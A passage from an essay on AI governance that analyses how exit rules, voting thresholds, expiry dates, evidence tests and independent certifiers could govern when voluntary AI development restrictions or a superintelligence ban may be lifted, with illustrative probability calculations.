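If the leader really is more careful than its rivals, a restriction with an exit is better than either racing or stopping unconditionally. If it isn't, the exit gains nothing, but stopping is still better than racing. Felstead observes that each laboratory may believe it is the careful one and so conclude that it should keep going. The argument therefore supports a restriction that ends if rivals refuse to match it more than it supports no restriction. It is also weaker against short pauses that let a developer keep its lead, such as Anthropic's six-week delay.

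Minority vetoes are another reason to make revocation easier. Under the seven-vote rule, any three directors can keep a limit that the other six consider harmful. They might be mistaken, or they might be withholding their votes to get something else, such as a larger budget for a project they favour.

Finally, a mistaken restriction might last far longer than anyone intended. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, would make extremely durable institutions possible. The goals of human institutions change as members retire, forget or change their minds. AI systems could store exact copies of an institution's goals in many places and consult fresh copies of the original AI in difficult cases. An institution run this way, if powerful enough to defend itself, could enforce a rule, such as a ban on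 certain weapons, for millions of years.

The essay argues only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it, and it assumes that engineers can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. It acknowledges that protecting liberal democracy may require some stability, but warns that a durable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential danger. Today's AI companies have the opposite problem, since their restrictions have rarely lasted long. The warning applies mainly to proposals that would let AI systems enforce a restriction without human control. The essay also describes a safer design, which would resist every change except those made by particular people. Those people would need a workable procedure for making changes.

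### Writing the exit in advance

None of these arguments requires the board to be free to leave whenever it likes. The developer can state the grounds for exit when it adopts the pledge, before it knows how much it will want to leave. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

Whoever decides whether a developer may lift its self-imposed limit should not profit from the decision. A board expecting billions in revenue from a larger model is badly placed to decide whether that model is safe. Outside arbitrators can also be biased, because they might be blamed for a disaster after lifting the limit but not for medical advances that a needless limit delayed. The rules could require written reasons for refusing to lift the limit as well as for lifting it, and let the developer appeal to a second body that also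 has no stake in the outcome.

Nobody can foresee every good reason to leave a pledge. Lohmann stresses that economists' models regularly turn out to be wrong, so institutions need a way to respond to events their designers did not imagine. The same seems true of AI, since Anthropic's capability tests became harder to interpret as its models improved. Besides its specific exit conditions, a pledge should therefore allow revocation for any other reason, subject to the supermajority and timelock.

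| Exit rule | If nobody acts | Main risk of abuse | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The restriction ends | Opponents delay the renewal vote | Keep the limit in force until the vote takes place |
| Evidence test | It continues | The developer repeats the test until it passes | Outside testers and a limit on retakes |
| Release if rivals defect | It continues | The developer exaggerates a rival's progress | An independent finding, and release only to match the breach |
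| Easier to tighten than to loosen | It continues | A brief majority imposes a lasting limit | Narrow votes to tighten expire unless seven directors confirm them |

Expiry dates prevent a forgotten restriction from lasting forever, but they make a high voting threshold weaken the restriction, because the votes are needed to keep it rather than revoke it. If renewal takes seven votes on a board of nine, and each director is independently right 70% of the time, a sound restriction lapses 54% of the time. If renewal takes five votes, the restriction lapses only 10% of the time, but over five yearly renewals it still has a 41% chance of ending by mistake. An expiry date suits a restriction that its authors expect to become unnecessary, but works badly for one that should last until somebody solves a difficult problem.

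Evidence tests allow developers to lift a restriction when evidence shows that the reason for it has been addressed. Under the scheme by Alaga and Schuett that Felstead discusses, developers investigate and reduce a dangerous capability, then resume work once the model meets defined safety thresholds. However, if a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test, and the developer can run five independent versions of the test, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once. The thresholds must also be based on the danger itself, not just on a measure that is easy to improve.

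Releasing developers from a restriction if their rivals defect addresses the argument against pausing alone, but it can make a joint restriction fragile. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year and one breach releases everybody, the agreement has a 23% chance of ending that year. Requiring breaches by two developers lowers the chance to 2.3%, but the others then remain bound after one developer breaches. A better response to a small breach might be to let the others match it while keeping the rest of the limit.

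A rule that takes five votes to tighten a limit and seven to loosen it favours caution when new risks appear suddenly, but it also lets unjustified limits accumulate. If directors are right 70% of the time, about one in ten unjustified proposals to tighten would pass, and the first attempt to reverse one that passed would fail 54% of the time. Letting narrowly approved changes expire after a year unless seven directors confirm them would keep most of the speed of the five-vote rule without making every mistake permanent. Some proposed chip rules would do the opposite and permit only loosening.

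### Who would certify that a ban can end?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would stay at least until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. A government could keep the ban even after both conditions were met.

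The statement is a short public appeal and doesn't name anyone to judge either condition. Scientific consensus depends on which scientists count. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build it, but a panel without them might lack important evidence. Governments could appoint an international panel whose voting members had no financial stake in AI, and let company researchers testify without voting. They would still have to decide how much disagreement a consensus allows. If the panel needed 90% agreement, about a tenth of its members could keep the ban in place, and whoever appointed them would hold much of the power to end it.

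Public support is easier to measure but harder to define. Poll results can change with the wording of a question or the week's news, and a referendum in one country would not show that people elsewhere accepted a risk they shared. Votes in national legislatures would make legislators clearly responsible for the decision, but would also expose it to lobbying by the companies that stood to gain. The governments involved would also have to agree on how many countries had to approve.

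Requiring both conditions guards against a mistake in either judgment but causes more delay. Suppose each certifier approves 70% of the time when its condition is met and 10% of the time when it isn't. If they judge independently, both approve only 1% of the time when neither condition is met, and 49% of the time when both are. If legislators just follow the scientific panel, the figures return to 10% and 70%, and the second condition adds no protection. The legislature would therefore need its own reasons for deciding, such as whether the public accepts the remaining risk and who would benefit.
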